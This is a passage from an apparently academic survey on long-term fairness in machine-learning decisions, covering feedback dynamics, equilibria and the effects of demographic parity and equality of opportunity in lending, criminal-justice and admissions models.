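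Even a genuinely unique equilibrium may never be reached. Suppose a rejected person has a 0.9 chance of being qualified next round and an accepted person has a 0.1 chance, whatever their present status. With the same scores and break-even point, the next rate is

$$0.9-0.8\,(3\alpha^2-2\alpha^3),$$

where the bracket is the share of the group that the bank approves. The only equilibrium is 0.5, but each round multiplies a small distance from it by −1.2. A group that starts at 0.60 drops to 0.38, rises to 0.64, and ends up alternating between about 0.15 and 0.85. When many people are qualified, the bank lowers its cutoff and accepts so many that few remain qualified. It then raises the cutoff, and most people qualify again.

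A fixed cutoff of 0.5 would end this cycle, because the multiplier would be −0.4. Slower responses would also end it. If only half the group reacted in each round, the multiplier under the re-optimised cutoff would be $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-1.2)=-0.1$, and the group would settle quickly. Mouzannar and colleagues do most of their analysis in continuous time for this reason, arguing that real populations change gradually. The contraction condition described earlier rules out both cycles and extra equilibria, but it is stronger than the condition in the uniqueness theorem.

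### When a constraint narrows the gap and when it widens it

Zhang and colleagues compare policies only in settings with a unique equilibrium. Their results depend on where the gap between the groups comes from.

| Difference between the groups | Effect of acceptance | Equality of opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions only | Helps people qualify | Narrows the gap | Narrows the gap |
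| Transitions only | Weakens motivation | Widens the gap | Widens the gap |
| Scores of unqualified people only | Helps people qualify | Narrows the gap | Narrows or reverses it |
| Scores differ, but the groups would end up equal unaided | Either | Creates a gap | Creates a gap |

In the first two rows, equally qualified members of the two groups get similar scores, but one group gains less from the same decision. Richer applicants, for instance, can pay for more tutoring after a rejection. If group A is behind, a constraint lowers A's cutoff and raises B's. When acceptance helps, A improves and B gets worse, and both end up between the two rates they would have reached without the constraint. The gap therefore narrows partly because B is harmed. When acceptance weakens motivation, accepting more people from A lowers A's rate further, and rejecting more people from B raises B's.

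Zhang and colleagues checked this with nine randomly drawn sets of transition probabilities for each case. In the leg-up case, the largest gap was about 61 percentage points without a constraint, 49 under equality of opportunity and 36 under demographic parity. In one of the lack-of-motivation sets, the gap grew from about 18 points without a constraint to 21 under equality of opportunity and 28 under demographic parity. Demographic parity changed the gap more than equality of opportunity did in all eighteen sets, whether the gap narrowed or widened.

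The third row covers groups whose qualified members have the same scores but whose unqualified members do not. Group A's unqualified members tend to score lower than B's. Zhang and colleagues describe the test as biased against A, but it could equally be described as more accurate for A, since it identifies A's unqualified members more reliably. A falls behind because fewer of its unqualified members get in by mistake and benefit from it. (The theorem also requires the institution's gain from a qualified person to be large enough relative to its loss from an unqualified one.)

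Equality of opportunity gives both groups the same cutoff here. It narrows the gap, but A stays behind because its unqualified members still get in less often. Demographic parity lowers A's cutoff below B's, which can put A ahead. It did so in five of nine simulated cases, but A's lead was never more than about 0.06 percentage points. In one of the other four, the gap was 26 points without a constraint, 17 under equality of opportunity and 0.2 under demographic parity.

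The case in the last row is unusual because two groups with different score distributions can reach the same qualification rate only if their transitions happen to offset that difference. A constraint then changes the cutoffs, helping one group and hurting the other. Zhang and colleagues show that such transitions exist for any score distributions, but they consider equality without a constraint much rarer than inequality without one. The result shows that a constraint can disrupt equality, but it is poor evidence of what constraints usually do.

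### Simulations with credit and criminal-justice data

Zhang and colleagues then used American FICO credit scores to set the starting point of a simulation. In the data, the repayment rate was 34% for the Black group, which made up 12% of the population, and 76% for the white group. They fitted a separate score distribution to repayers and defaulters in each group. They chose the transition probabilities themselves and assumed that acceptance always helped borrowers, in line with studies of group lending in which training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment.

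The first experiments used the same transitions for both groups and covered 25 combinations. All had an equilibrium, and where a gap remained, the Black group generally stayed behind. Demographic parity brought the groups close to equality in most settings. Equality of opportunity was less reliable. It could bring the groups to equality when rejection did little damage to qualified people, but when qualified people rarely stayed qualified after a rejection, it widened the gap as acceptance became more helpful to unqualified people.

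This failure doesn't contradict the theorem in the third row of the table, which assumes that qualified members of both groups have identical scores. The fitted FICO distributions may not meet that assumption. When Zhang and colleagues gave the Black group less favourable transitions, the gap grew under every policy. The simulations therefore support parity over equality of opportunity only if loans help borrowers and both groups respond to decisions in much the same way, and the FICO data can't establish either condition.

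The other experiment used COMPAS data on 5,278 defendants. COMPAS is a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts. Here the model's "qualification rate" is the reoffending rate, and "acceptance" is incarceration. The simulation retrained a classifier as the reoffending rate changed, treated the population as one group and imposed no fairness constraint.

When incarceration reduced reoffending, 29% of 125 transition settings oscillated. A high reoffending rate led to more incarceration, which lowered the rate and so led to less incarceration. A stricter standard for incarceration reduced the share of oscillating settings to 12%, and a looser one raised it to 36%. When incarceration increased reoffending, none oscillated.

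The mathematics predicts this zero for one group without a fairness constraint. In that case, acceptance raises the chance of being qualified next round, so the moving cutoff adds a positive amount to the map's slope. The rest of the slope, $g_1-g_0$, is always above −1, so the total slope is too. A group can alternate between two rates only if the average slope between them is exactly −1.

Two reviewers of Zhang and colleagues' work for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, challenged the assumption that incarceration reduces reoffending and cited studies suggesting the opposite. One added that courts use COMPAS to decide on detention before trial, not prison sentences. If those studies are right, the realistic case is the one without oscillation. The experiment shows that cycles can arise with a complicated score distribution, but it gives no reason to expect them in actual reoffending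 rates.

### Raising one group's selection rate or lowering the other's

An institution can satisfy demographic parity by selecting more people from the disadvantaged group or fewer from the advantaged one. This choice is easy to isolate in the model of Mouzannar and colleagues, where the institution sees exactly who is qualified. Suppose 30% of the disadvantaged group, A, and 60% of the advantaged group, B, are qualified. The institution can select 30% of each group by taking all of A's qualified members and half of B's. It can also select 60% of each group by taking everyone qualified in both groups and about 43% of A's unqualified members.

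The institution equalises the selection rates by raising A's or lowering B's, whichever is more profitable. Raising the common rate brings in qualified people from B and unqualified people from A, so the institution chooses the higher rate if $p_Bu_+\ge p_Au_-$. If B is 70% of the population and a qualified person earns the institution 1, it raises A's rate when an unqualified person costs 2, because 0.7 exceeds 0.6. It lowers B's rate when an unqualified person costs 3, because 0.7 is less than 0.9.

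The long-run difference can be very large. In the earlier example, people count selected members of their group as qualified and copy the majority. The groups again start at 0.3 and 0.7.

| Policy | A and B after one round | After two rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.216 and 0.784 | 0.120 and 0.880 | 0 and 1 |
| Parity by selecting fewer from B | 0.216 and 0.384 | 0.120 and 0.177 | Both 0 |
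| Parity by selecting more from A | 0.616 and 0.784 | 0.823 and 0.880 | Both 1 |

Both versions of parity remove the gap, one by lowering B and the other by raising A. Mouzannar and colleagues prove a more general result. When there are several equilibria and qualified people are at least as likely as unqualified people to be qualified next round, selecting fewer people from the advantaged group leads to equality between the groups from almost any starting point. But the institution's long-run gain is then no higher than without the constraint, and the population may be less qualified. Selecting more people from the disadvantaged group isn't guaranteed to produce equality, but if it does, the institution's long-run gain is at least as high as without the constraint.

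Parity can widen the gap between groups if selecting unqualified people lowers a group's future qualification rate. Suppose a group's rate next round is 60% if the institution selects only qualified people, and 1.5 points lower for every 1% of the group that is unqualified but selected. Without a constraint, the institution selects only qualified people, and both groups reach 60% after one round. With parity, if A starts 10 points behind B, the institution selects unqualified people equal to 10% of A. A is then 15 points behind in the next round and 22.5 points behind in the one after.

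Selecting unqualified people is at the centre of a long dispute over affirmative action in American universities. The "mismatch hypothesis" holds that admitting less prepared students leaves fewer of them qualified in the end. Mouzannar and colleagues conclude that either side can be right, depending on the dynamics. Selecting an unqualified person helps in the table because others treat that person as a role model, but hurts in the second example because the group's members have less reason to qualify.

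Parity may even make the institution more money in the long run when the groups would have become equal anyway. The institution loses money on unqualified people at first, but gains if A catches up sooner. Suppose B is 70% of the population, the gain is 1, the loss is 2, and the gap would shrink by 5% a round without parity. By the theorem, a long-run gain is then certain if parity shrinks the gap by at least about 38% a round. That is a demanding standard, but parity might also be profitable at slower speeds because the condition is only a sufficient one.

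### Lenders who look further ahead

The lending model in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* reverses one of these conclusions. In it, a lender who maximises only this round's profit never moves the cutoff, so the danger comes from a lender who plans ahead. Such a lender may accept losses to improve a group's finances if later profits will cover the losses, and may give up on a group that would take too long to recover.

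Williams and Kolter illustrate this with an interest rate of 25% and a discount factor of 0.6. They report that groups with a starting mean repayment probability of at least 0.76 end at 0.976, while all others end at 0.617. They compare this to the "Matthew effect", in which early advantages lead to larger ones.

As shown earlier, the published update rule can't keep any group's mean above about 0.71 here, so a group that starts at 0.8 must eventually fall below 0.76. From then on the lender would treat it like any other group below 0.76, and it would also end at 0.617. Perhaps the simulation used a different rule from the published one. The economic argument remains plausible, but this example doesn't demonstrate it.

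Williams and Kolter state that groups always reach parity when the lender is under a fairness constraint. Their class of constraints includes demographic parity, equality of opportunity and a single cutoff for everyone. Under all of them, the group with the lower mean never faces the higher cutoff. They also cap the interest rate, which they take to keep the lender at least as strict as would be best for borrowers. When the lender is at least that strict, a lower cutoff leads to a higher equilibrium. The group that is behind therefore moves towards an equilibrium at least as high as the other group's, and the two must reach parity along the way.

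The argument would be sound if the means moved continuously. In discrete rounds, the group that is behind could overtake the other in a single round. The cutoffs would then swap, and the other group might overtake it in turn. Williams and Kolter don't address this. The groups did converge in their credit-score simulation, and under demographic parity they did so after a temporary fall in the white group's mean.

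### When only the best applicants get in

Competition for a fixed number of places produces the harshest outcome. Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, model an institution that accepts the $n$ people with the highest scores. In each group, scores follow an exponential distribution, in which low scores are common and very high ones rare. A group's mean score $\mu$ changes according to

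$$\mu_{t+1}=(1-\ell)\mu_t+b\times\text{acceptance rate},$$

where $\ell$ is the share of the score that people lose each round and $b$ is the benefit of acceptance.

Their example has 100 people in a protected group, 200 others and 50 places, with $\ell=0.5$ and $b=5$. If the protected group has a mean of zero, none of its members get in and its mean stays at zero. The others get in at a rate of 25%, and their mean settles at $5\times0.25/0.5=2.5$. This exclusion is stable, so if the protected group's mean rose slightly, it would fall back to zero.

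Equal means are also an equilibrium, at $5\times\tfrac{50}{300}/0.5=\tfrac53$, but an unstable one. Near it, each round multiplies a small gap by

$$1-\ell-\ell\ln\frac{n}{m},$$

where $m$ is the total population. Here the multiplier is about 1.4. It is above 1 whenever there are places for fewer than about 37% of the population. The top of an exponential distribution is very sensitive to its mean, so a small lead in average score brings a much larger lead in places.

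Demographic parity gives both groups the same acceptance rate, so they now benefit equally from acceptance and the gap between them halves each round. Both groups settle at 5/3, where accepting the best people regardless of group satisfies parity without any adjustment.

Paaßen and colleagues stress that the excluding institution is perfectly accurate and satisfies almost every other common fairness definition. This is partly by construction, since they define success as being among the top $n$. An institution that cared about the scores themselves would see a difference, because the people it accepts average about 6.0 under exclusion and 4.7 under parity. The population's overall mean is 5/3 either way, because there are always 50 places. Parity here moves benefits from one group to the other and creates none, unlike the version in Mouzannar and colleagues' model that raises A without lowering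 B.

### Why the models disagree

The main disagreement is over whether the profit-maximising cutoff changes with the population. Jabbari and Wang distinguish between models where people's scores change and models where their qualifications change. In Williams and Kolter's model, people move to new repayment probabilities, but a person with a probability of 0.8 is always worth the same to the bank, so the short-sighted cutoff can stay the same. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the score is only evidence about a hidden status, and the same score becomes stronger evidence as the group improves.

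| Model | What creates the feedback | Can identical groups split without a constraint? | What demographic parity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The same score means more in a more qualified group | Yes, if there are several equilibria | Narrows, widens or reverses the gap |
| Mouzannar and colleagues | People respond to their group's selection rate | Yes | Equalises up or down, or fails |
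| Williams and Kolter | The lender plans ahead | Reportedly | Equalises |
| Paaßen and colleagues | Groups compete for fixed places | Yes | Equalises |

Parity does best in the last two models partly because, in both, acceptance generally helps and the groups differ only in their starting points. If the groups also respond differently to the same decision, we can't expect equal treatment in each round to make them equal. Zhang and colleagues allow for such differences, which is why parity in their leg-up case usually narrows the gap without closing it.

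They also assume that people respond only to the decisions made about them. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that people may instead react to how an institution treats their whole group, as in Mouzannar and colleagues' model. This would matter most for groups that the institution almost never accepts, since even their qualified members might stop trying.

Restricting the comparison to unique equilibria makes fairness constraints look less useful than they may be. If two groups differ only in their starting points, and each has only one equilibrium and reaches it, they become equal without a constraint, so adding one can't improve their long-run equality. A constraint can help most when there are several equilibria and one group is at the worst of them only because of its history, as in the example where the groups settled at 0.2 and 0.8. Zhang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

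## Choosing a policy that leads to a fair equilibrium

An institution that wants equal qualification rates in the long run can first choose an equilibrium with equal rates and then look for a policy that leads to it. Some equilibria are unreachable for one of the groups, and others have equal rates only because the policy holds one group back.

### Which equilibria a threshold can reach

In the earlier fixed-threshold example, two groups facing one threshold settled at qualification rates of 0.5 and one third, because acceptance helped one of them more. Call the group that gains less from acceptance A and the other B. These are their chances of being qualified in the next round:

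| | A, if rejected | A, if accepted | B, if rejected | B, if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified now | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Qualified now | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Acceptance helps everyone here, so lowering the threshold always raises the equilibrium rate, which is lowest when the institution rejects everybody and highest when it accepts everybody. If it rejects everybody, 10% of unqualified people become qualified each round and 40% of qualified people become unqualified, so both groups settle at $0.1/(0.1+0.4)=0.2$. If it accepts everybody, B settles at $0.4/(0.4+0.1)=0.8$ and A at $0.2/(0.2+0.2)=0.5$. B can therefore reach any rate from 0.2 to 0.8, and A any rate from 0.2 to 0.5.

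Zhang and colleagues prove the general result that if acceptance helps everyone, or harms everyone, separate thresholds can bring two groups to the same rate exactly when the ranges of rates they can reach overlap. The intervals in their proposition bound $1/\alpha-1$, the number of unqualified people for each qualified one, and not the rate $\alpha$. In this example, the interval is 0.25 to 4 for B and 1 to 4 for A. The overlap is 1 to 4, so the groups can have equal rates between 0.2 and 0.5. The published statement mistakenly picks the equal rate itself from the overlap, which would give a rate above 1 here, but the proof correctly uses $1/\alpha-1$.

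A fixed threshold for each group is enough to reach any of these rates. A threshold that falls as the group improves can fail even if it has the right value at the target, although the proof suggests it would work. The re-optimising bank described earlier had such a threshold, with the right value for an equilibrium of 0.5, but its two groups still drifted away to 0.2 and 0.8.

### Equality by holding one group back

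This example shows how much utility the institution gives up for equality. Scores run from 0 to 1, with densities $2x$ for qualified people and $2(1-x)$ for unqualified people, as in the re-optimising example. The groups are equally large, and the institution gains 1 from each qualified person it accepts and loses 1 on each unqualified one. The table shows the long-run result of several policies.

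| Policy | A's rate | B's rate | A accepted | B accepted | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff of 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 42% | 50% | 0.167 |
| Equal rates of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 50% | 0.125 |
| Equal rates of 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 64% | 33% | 0.120 |
| Equal rates of one third | 0.33 | 0.33 | 42% | 22% | 0.096 |
| Equal rates of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Accept everyone | 0.50 | 0.80 | 100% | 100% | 0.300 |

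Equality at one third leaves A where it was under the common cutoff and lowers B by cutting its acceptance rate from 50% to 22%. Equality at 0.5 is much better, since it raises A and leaves B where it was. But it requires the institution to accept every member of A and permanently reject half of B. This policy violates demographic parity and equality of opportunity in every round, and a law against separate cutoffs would forbid it. With a common cutoff, these groups become equal only if the institution accepts nobody.

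Even equality at 0.5 leaves B worse off than it could be, because accepting everyone would raise B to 0.8 without lowering A, and the institution would gain more too. Rejecting half of B helps A only through something outside the model, such as a shortage of places or a job market where members of A and B compete. Without such a factor, it is hard to say who benefits from the equality.

The institution's own interests can make this worse. Suppose that accepting an unqualified person costs it 4 instead of 1. The most profitable of the equal equilibria then has a qualification rate of about 0.215, and the institution accepts roughly 4% of A and 2.5% of B. An institution told to maximise profit subject to equal qualification rates would therefore reject almost everyone. A sensible constraint would also set a minimum qualification rate for each group, such as the rate the group would have reached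 under the old policy.

Some institutions can't use unequal acceptance rates, because violating a static fairness metric could lead to a lawsuit. Zhang and colleagues show that these institutions can still raise qualification rates by accepting more people from both groups than would maximize the current round's profit. If acceptance helps people qualify, lowering both groups' cutoffs in every state of the population, while still satisfying the metric, raises both groups' equilibrium qualification rates. It can also raise the institution's long-run gain.

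In the two-group example under equality of opportunity, again with a loss of 1, a short-sighted institution ends up with a common cutoff of about 0.69, and the groups' qualification rates settle at 0.27 and 0.34. If it always sets the cutoff 0.1 below the most profitable one, the rates settle at 0.35 and 0.54, and its gain per person almost doubles, from 0.094 to 0.185. However, the gap between the groups grows from 7 to 19 percentage points, because B gains more from each acceptance. The theorem is about raising qualification and doesn't imply that the groups will become more equal.

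### Changing what happens after the decision

If two groups' ranges don't overlap, no choice of thresholds can make their qualification rates equal. Suppose A's unqualified members had a 0.05 chance of qualifying after a rejection and 0.1 after an acceptance, and its qualified members had a 0.4 chance of staying qualified after a rejection and 0.5 after an acceptance. A could then reach only rates from 0.08 to 0.17, while B's lowest rate is 0.2. The remaining option is a *transition intervention*, which changes the probabilities themselves, for instance through training or financial support. If support raised the chance that accepted, qualified members of A stay qualified from 0.5 to 0.8, A's range would extend up to one third and overlap with B's.

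Zhang and colleagues prove that when a group's equilibrium is unique, raising any of its four transition probabilities raises its equilibrium rate. They suggest supporting rejected people as well as accepted ones. To compare the options, suppose a programme adds 10 percentage points to one of the original A's four probabilities, under the common cutoff of 0.5.

| Who gets the support | Share of A before the programme | A's new equilibrium |
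|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 0.333 |
| Rejected, unqualified | 50% | 0.444 |
| Accepted, qualified | 25% | 0.417 |
| Accepted, unqualified | 17% | 0.375 |
| Rejected, qualified | 8% | 0.357 |

The largest improvement comes from supporting people the institution turned away, whom it might not consider its responsibility, but only because there are so many of them. The gain per person supported each round at the new equilibrium is the same in all four cases. If one kind of support costs less per person, it therefore brings more improvement for the same money in this model.

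### Solving for one policy that works from any start

With two states, qualified and unqualified, a threshold is easy to work out by hand. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (the 2024 version) gives a method for many score levels. The method's target is a *stationary distribution*, in which the share of people at each score stays the same from one round to the next.

For each group, three things determine how people move from score $x$ to score $k$: the policy $\pi$, the chance $\ell$ of each repayment outcome $y$, and the chance $g$ of each score change after decision $d$. Together they give

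$$P_\pi(k\mid x)=\sum_{d,y}g(k\mid x,d,y)\,\pi(d\mid x)\,\ell(y\mid x),$$

where each factor may also depend on the group. A distribution $\mu$ is stationary if $\mu=\mu P_\pi$. Rateike and colleagues then search for the policy whose stationary distribution is best by some measure, such as the bank's profit, subject to a fairness limit that applies at that distribution. They also require each group's chain to be irreducible and aperiodic, the conditions given earlier for a group to approach its stationary distribution from any starting point.

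The bank never has to update this policy, so two people with the same score and group have the same chance of a loan whether they apply in year one or year twenty. Another bank could use it for a different mix of applicants if repayment and score changes work the same way there. The convergence requirement also rules out policies that strand people below a cutoff, as in the earlier example of groups stuck at 500 and 600. But it doesn't limit how long people wait for a loan. A policy that approves applicants below the cutoff with probability 0.001 meets the requirement, although they would wait 1,000 rounds on average.

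To test for convergence with $n$ scores, Rateike and colleagues check that a person could be at any score after exactly $n$ rounds, whatever their starting score. Passing this test is sufficient for convergence but not necessary in general, although they describe it as necessary. With four scores, for example, some convergent chains need as many as ten rounds before a person could be at any score. The test is both necessary and sufficient if people at every score have some chance of staying there.

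A more practical difficulty is that the paper's search could miss a better policy. It starts from a policy that approves everyone with probability one half and improves it step by step. The paper describes the problem as linear when there are finitely many scores, but the stationary distribution doesn't change linearly with the approval probabilities, for the reason given earlier for discounted shares of time. Rateike and colleagues sensibly suggest that if no solution exists, the policymaker should redefine the fair state or drop the requirement that the population settle, but a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists.

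### The simulation and the cost of getting there

They tested the method on American credit scores, grouped into four levels. A repaid loan earned the bank 0.2 and a default cost it 0.8. The policy had to maximise long-run profit, and the gap in approval rates among people who would repay could be at most 0.01.

The policy reached the same distribution from a range of random starting populations, and that distribution met the limit. Rateike and colleagues compared the policy with two banks that retrained their models every round, one pursuing only profit and the other also penalising unfairness. The long-term policy earned only slightly less than the profit-only bank and became about as fair as the other, which had achieved fairness by lending to everyone. Both retrained banks' results fluctuated a lot from round to round, partly because these banks kept learning from new samples, while the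 long-term policy was based on known probabilities.

The assumed dynamics are also puzzling. A default or refusal leaves the score unchanged, and a repayment is likely to raise it. Scores can therefore fall only after a repayment, and if they never fell, the chain wouldn't be irreducible. The simulation demonstrates the method rather than forecasting a real credit market.

The policy's limit on unfairness applies only at equilibrium. In a second simulation, based on the COMPAS data on defendants, the gap at equilibrium was about 0.009. Over 200 rounds the gaps added up to 3.3, while a steady gap of 0.009 would have added up to only 1.8. The transition to equilibrium therefore accounted for nearly half the total unfairness. It did not reduce the decision-maker's total gain, which was slightly higher over the 200 rounds than 200 times its gain at equilibrium.

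An earlier version of *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* compares two targets. One is profit with equality of opportunity, as above, and the other is the highest possible repayment ability across the population, for a non-profit lender that must not lose money at equilibrium. When only loans changed people's scores, the non-profit's policy accumulated less inequality of opportunity over roughly the first 40 rounds than the policy designed to limit it, but then became highly unfair. Anyone who cared about long-run equality of opportunity would have chosen the wrong policy based on a 40-round trial. The non-profit also made a small cumulative loss, because its break-even condition, like the other policy's fairness condition, applied only at equilibrium. A real lender would need enough reserves to cover its losses until then.

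One way to reduce these early harms is to help people directly, for example with a subsidy that raises their scores once. Rateike and colleagues point out that such one-time help can't change the equilibrium if the policy and the transitions stay the same. In the two-group example, if a single training programme lifted A from one third to 0.5 and the common cutoff stayed at 0.5, A would be back down to 0.35 five rounds later.

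They simulated a one-off shift in scores at round three. It brought two of the three populations closer to fairness on the way to equilibrium, and one of these was fair from round seven on. It made the third population less fair for a while and lengthened its path to equilibrium. So a subsidy can make the transition fairer, but a poorly targeted one makes it less fair. They also simulated a lasting change, in which rejected applicants received advice on improving their scores. The new equilibrium was still fair, and the bank approved about 94% of people likely to repay, up from 81%.

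The claim that one-off help fades depends on there being a single equilibrium. Under the re-optimising bank, if a single programme lifted a group from 0.2 to 0.55, just past the unstable equilibrium, the group would then climb to 0.8 without further help. When a group is stuck at the lower of two equilibria because of its history, temporary support may be the best policy available.

### When admissions change who applies

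So far the groups have kept their sizes and only their qualifications have changed. Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, study a different kind of equilibrium, in the make-up of the applicant pool. Colleges want a minority group to reach a target share of those they admit, say 40%. If the group's share of admissions is higher than its share of applicants, more of its members apply next time:

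$$\text{next share of applicants}=s+\eta\,(a-s),$$

where $s$ is the minority's present share of applicants, $a$ is its share of admissions and $\eta$ is the speed of the response. (In the full model this is the expected share, and the actual one varies by chance.) Each college maximises the average score of the students it admits, minus a fairness weight times the squared distance between $a$ and the target.

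If both groups have the same spread of scores, a college that ignores fairness admits them in proportion to their applications, so $a=s$ and the pool never changes. With any positive fairness weight, the college moves $a$ towards the target, and the pool follows. Nothing moves the pool back, so it converges to the target. Puranik and colleagues prove this for any number of ranked colleges, assuming a large pool and a response that weakens over time, but not too quickly. The weight affects only how long convergence takes. Suppose minority students are 25% of applicants, a single college puts 10% of the weight on the target and 90% on the highest-scoring class, and $\eta=0.5$. The college admits 26.5% minority students, their share of the next pool is 25.75%, and the distance to the target shrinks by 5% a round. With equal weights, it would shrink by 25% a round.

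If the minority's scores are lower, the weight determines where the pool ends up. For example, if the minority's share of the highest-scoring class is always 2 percentage points below its share of applicants, the pool settles where the pull towards the target offsets those 2 points.

| Weight on the target | Minority share at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 38% |

A college that started at 25% and chose the smallest of these weights would lose minority applicants while believing it was encouraging them. Puranik and colleagues have no proof for unequal scores, but their simulations show the same dependence on the weight. In one, the average score was 4.9 for the minority and 5 for the majority. Another used American law-school data, where the difference was much larger. In both, the pool came close to its target of 50% only with a high weight.

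At every equilibrium in the table, the minority's share of admissions equals its share of applicants, so the two groups have equal admission rates. Demographic parity therefore holds whether the minority's share is 22% or 38%, and an auditor who checked only that metric couldn't tell whether the college had met its target. Here too, one group gains only when the other loses, because the model keeps the expected number of applicants constant and each additional minority applicant replaces a majority applicant.

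The result depends on who inspires future applicants. In one variant, only *role models*, the highest-scoring students at each college, do. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 250 of them from the minority, with the same spread of scores in both groups. The top college has 100 places and admits the best 35 minority and the best 65 majority applicants. The second college has 50 places and admits the next 15 minority and the next 35 majority applicants. The best minority student at the second college is at about the 86th percentile, and all 35 majority students there score higher. If the top half of each class are role models, minority students make up about a quarter of them at the first college and none at the second, or 17% overall. So although minority students received a third of all places, their share of the next pool will fall below 25%.

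Puranik and colleagues prove that this feedback can eventually remove almost all minority applicants if the standard for being a role model is high enough. In their simulations, a central coordinator choosing for all the colleges brought the applicant pool close to the target, although they describe its early decisions as undesirable in practice. The alternative is to support admitted students so that more of them succeed and become role models, which is again a transition intervention. Nobody yet has the long-term data to determine which version of the feedback is more accurate.

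### Equal on average, apart by chance

A policy can lead to a fair equilibrium without keeping the groups equal afterward, as the gaps that arise by chance in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* showed. The college in that model has places for a share $c$ of each generation. It admits successful people first and fills any remaining places with others, admitting equally successful members of the two groups at equal rates. The paper proves that this is the only deterministic rule that is meritocratic, treats the groups equally and fills every place.

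Graduates, or their children in the next generation, succeed with probability $p$. Successful people who aren't admitted keep their status with a lower probability, and unsuccessful people who aren't admitted stay unsuccessful. On average, the two groups converge to the same success rate, $cp$, whatever their starting rates. With places for 30% of people ($c = 0.3$) and a 90% success rate for graduates ($p = 0.9$), 27% of each group is successful.

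Near this equilibrium, about 86% of any gap between the groups carries over to the next generation on average, and chance adds a new gap. With 100 people in each group, the gap added in one generation has a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. Because old gaps take time to fade, the total gap has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points once the starting point no longer matters. With 10,000 people in each group, that standard deviation is about half a point.

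If graduates succeed 99% of the time, the typical gap is about the same size, but it takes roughly 48 generations to halve instead of five. At that pace, people living through a gap could not tell bad luck from permanent disadvantage.

An institution that notices a gap of 5 points between two groups of 100 needs to know whether the gap reinforces itself. If it doesn't, the gap will fade, though perhaps too slowly to help those affected. But if the leading group also has the network advantage described earlier, waiting can make the gap permanent. Pokharel and colleagues tested this in a more detailed simulation with continuous ability scores and 500 people in each group. They gave the leading group's rejected members an average boost of 0.06 per generation, on a scale where initial abilities had a standard deviation of 1. That was enough for the leading group to take about 60% of the places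 in the long run, and with boosts of 0.24 or more it often took over 70%.

More places weaken this effect. In the simpler model, and assuming that success never lasts without college or a network advantage, the trailing group ends up with no successful members once the network advantage reaches

$$\frac{2c(1-p)}{1-2c}.$$

With $p=0.9$, this gives the 15 percentage points mentioned earlier when the college has places for 30% of the population, and 40 points when it has places for 40%. Expanding the college by a third makes complete exclusion much less likely, without any rule that refers to the groups.

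## When the dynamics are unknown, misjudged or partly hidden

The methods described so far mostly assume that the institution knows how people respond to its decisions. A real lender has to learn this from its own applicants, may judge one group less accurately than another, and rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Exploring first, then committing

A lender that doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate them by trying different decisions and recording the results, but it should treat people fairly during the trial too. Wen and colleagues use *explore-then-commit*. Each new applicant starts an *episode* of $T$ rounds. For the first $N_0$ applicants, the lender decides every loan by a coin toss. It then estimates the transition probabilities by counting, so if 60 of 100 approved applicants in some state moved up a score, the estimate is 0.6. It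 computes the best fair policy under these estimates and uses it for all later applicants.

The coin satisfies demographic parity if the individual reward is 1 per loan, and it also takes applicants through every reachable state. The scheme doesn't extend to state-dependent rewards such as score changes, because the lender then starts without a policy it knows to be fair.

*Regret* is the total reward that the lender loses, over $N$ applicants, by not knowing the dynamics from the start. The cost of the trial is proportional to $N_0$. The errors in the estimates shrink like $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, so later applicants cost about $N/\sqrt{N_0}$ in total. The sum is smallest when $N_0$ is proportional to $N^{2/3}$. Wen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the lender uses is fair and the regret is of order

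$$\left(N^{2/3}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\log\frac1\delta.$$

With eight times as many applicants, the first term is only four times as large, so the average loss per applicant halves.

The theorem compares the lender's reward with that of the best policy under a stricter disparity limit, which makes the benchmark easier to match. If the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the lender aims for a disparity of 0.05 under its estimates, which guarantees at most 0.1 in reality. The benchmark policy's disparity can be at most 0.025.

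The trial would also be impossibly long under the published formula. Suppose there are 20 states, two actions, ten rounds per applicant and rewards of at most 1, and that coin tosses lead to all forty state-action pairs equally often. For an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives an $N_0$ of about $8.5\times10^{14}$, roughly 100,000 times the world's population. This is a worst-case figure, and a real lender would need far fewer applicants. But $N_0$ also grows with the inverse square of the share of time spent on the least visited pair. In the 20-state chain that Jabbari and colleagues used to prove that learning under their merit rule is slow, coin tosses reach the last state so rarely that this share is about one in a million. The formula therefore still includes the long wait they proved, as part of a constant.

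### Learning throughout

*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) lets the lender keep learning instead of stopping after a trial. The state describes the whole population, and the action is a pair of cutoffs, one per group. The state and action can both vary continuously, so the lender can no longer estimate the dynamics by counting transitions. The lender maximises its total reward over $H$ rounds, subject to a limit on total disparity. Disparity in a round is half the squared gap, so one round with a gap of 0.4 counts as much as four rounds with a gap of 0.2.

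The L-UCBFair algorithm estimates the future reward and future fairness from each choice of cutoffs, adding a bonus for choices it has rarely tried to encourage exploration. It then combines the two estimates using a fairness weight and favours the choices with the highest totals. After each episode, it raises the weight if the estimated disparity was over the limit and lowers it otherwise. Since there are infinitely many possible cutoffs, the algorithm divides them into regions, picks a region, and draws the cutoffs at random from it.

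The guarantee needs three main assumptions. Some policy must meet the disparity limit with room to spare. The transitions, the reward and the fairness measure must all be weighted sums of $d$ known features of the state and the cutoffs. And nearby cutoffs must have similar features. Under these conditions, with high probability, the regret over $K$ episodes and the *distortion*, meaning the total disparity above the limit, both grow no faster than about

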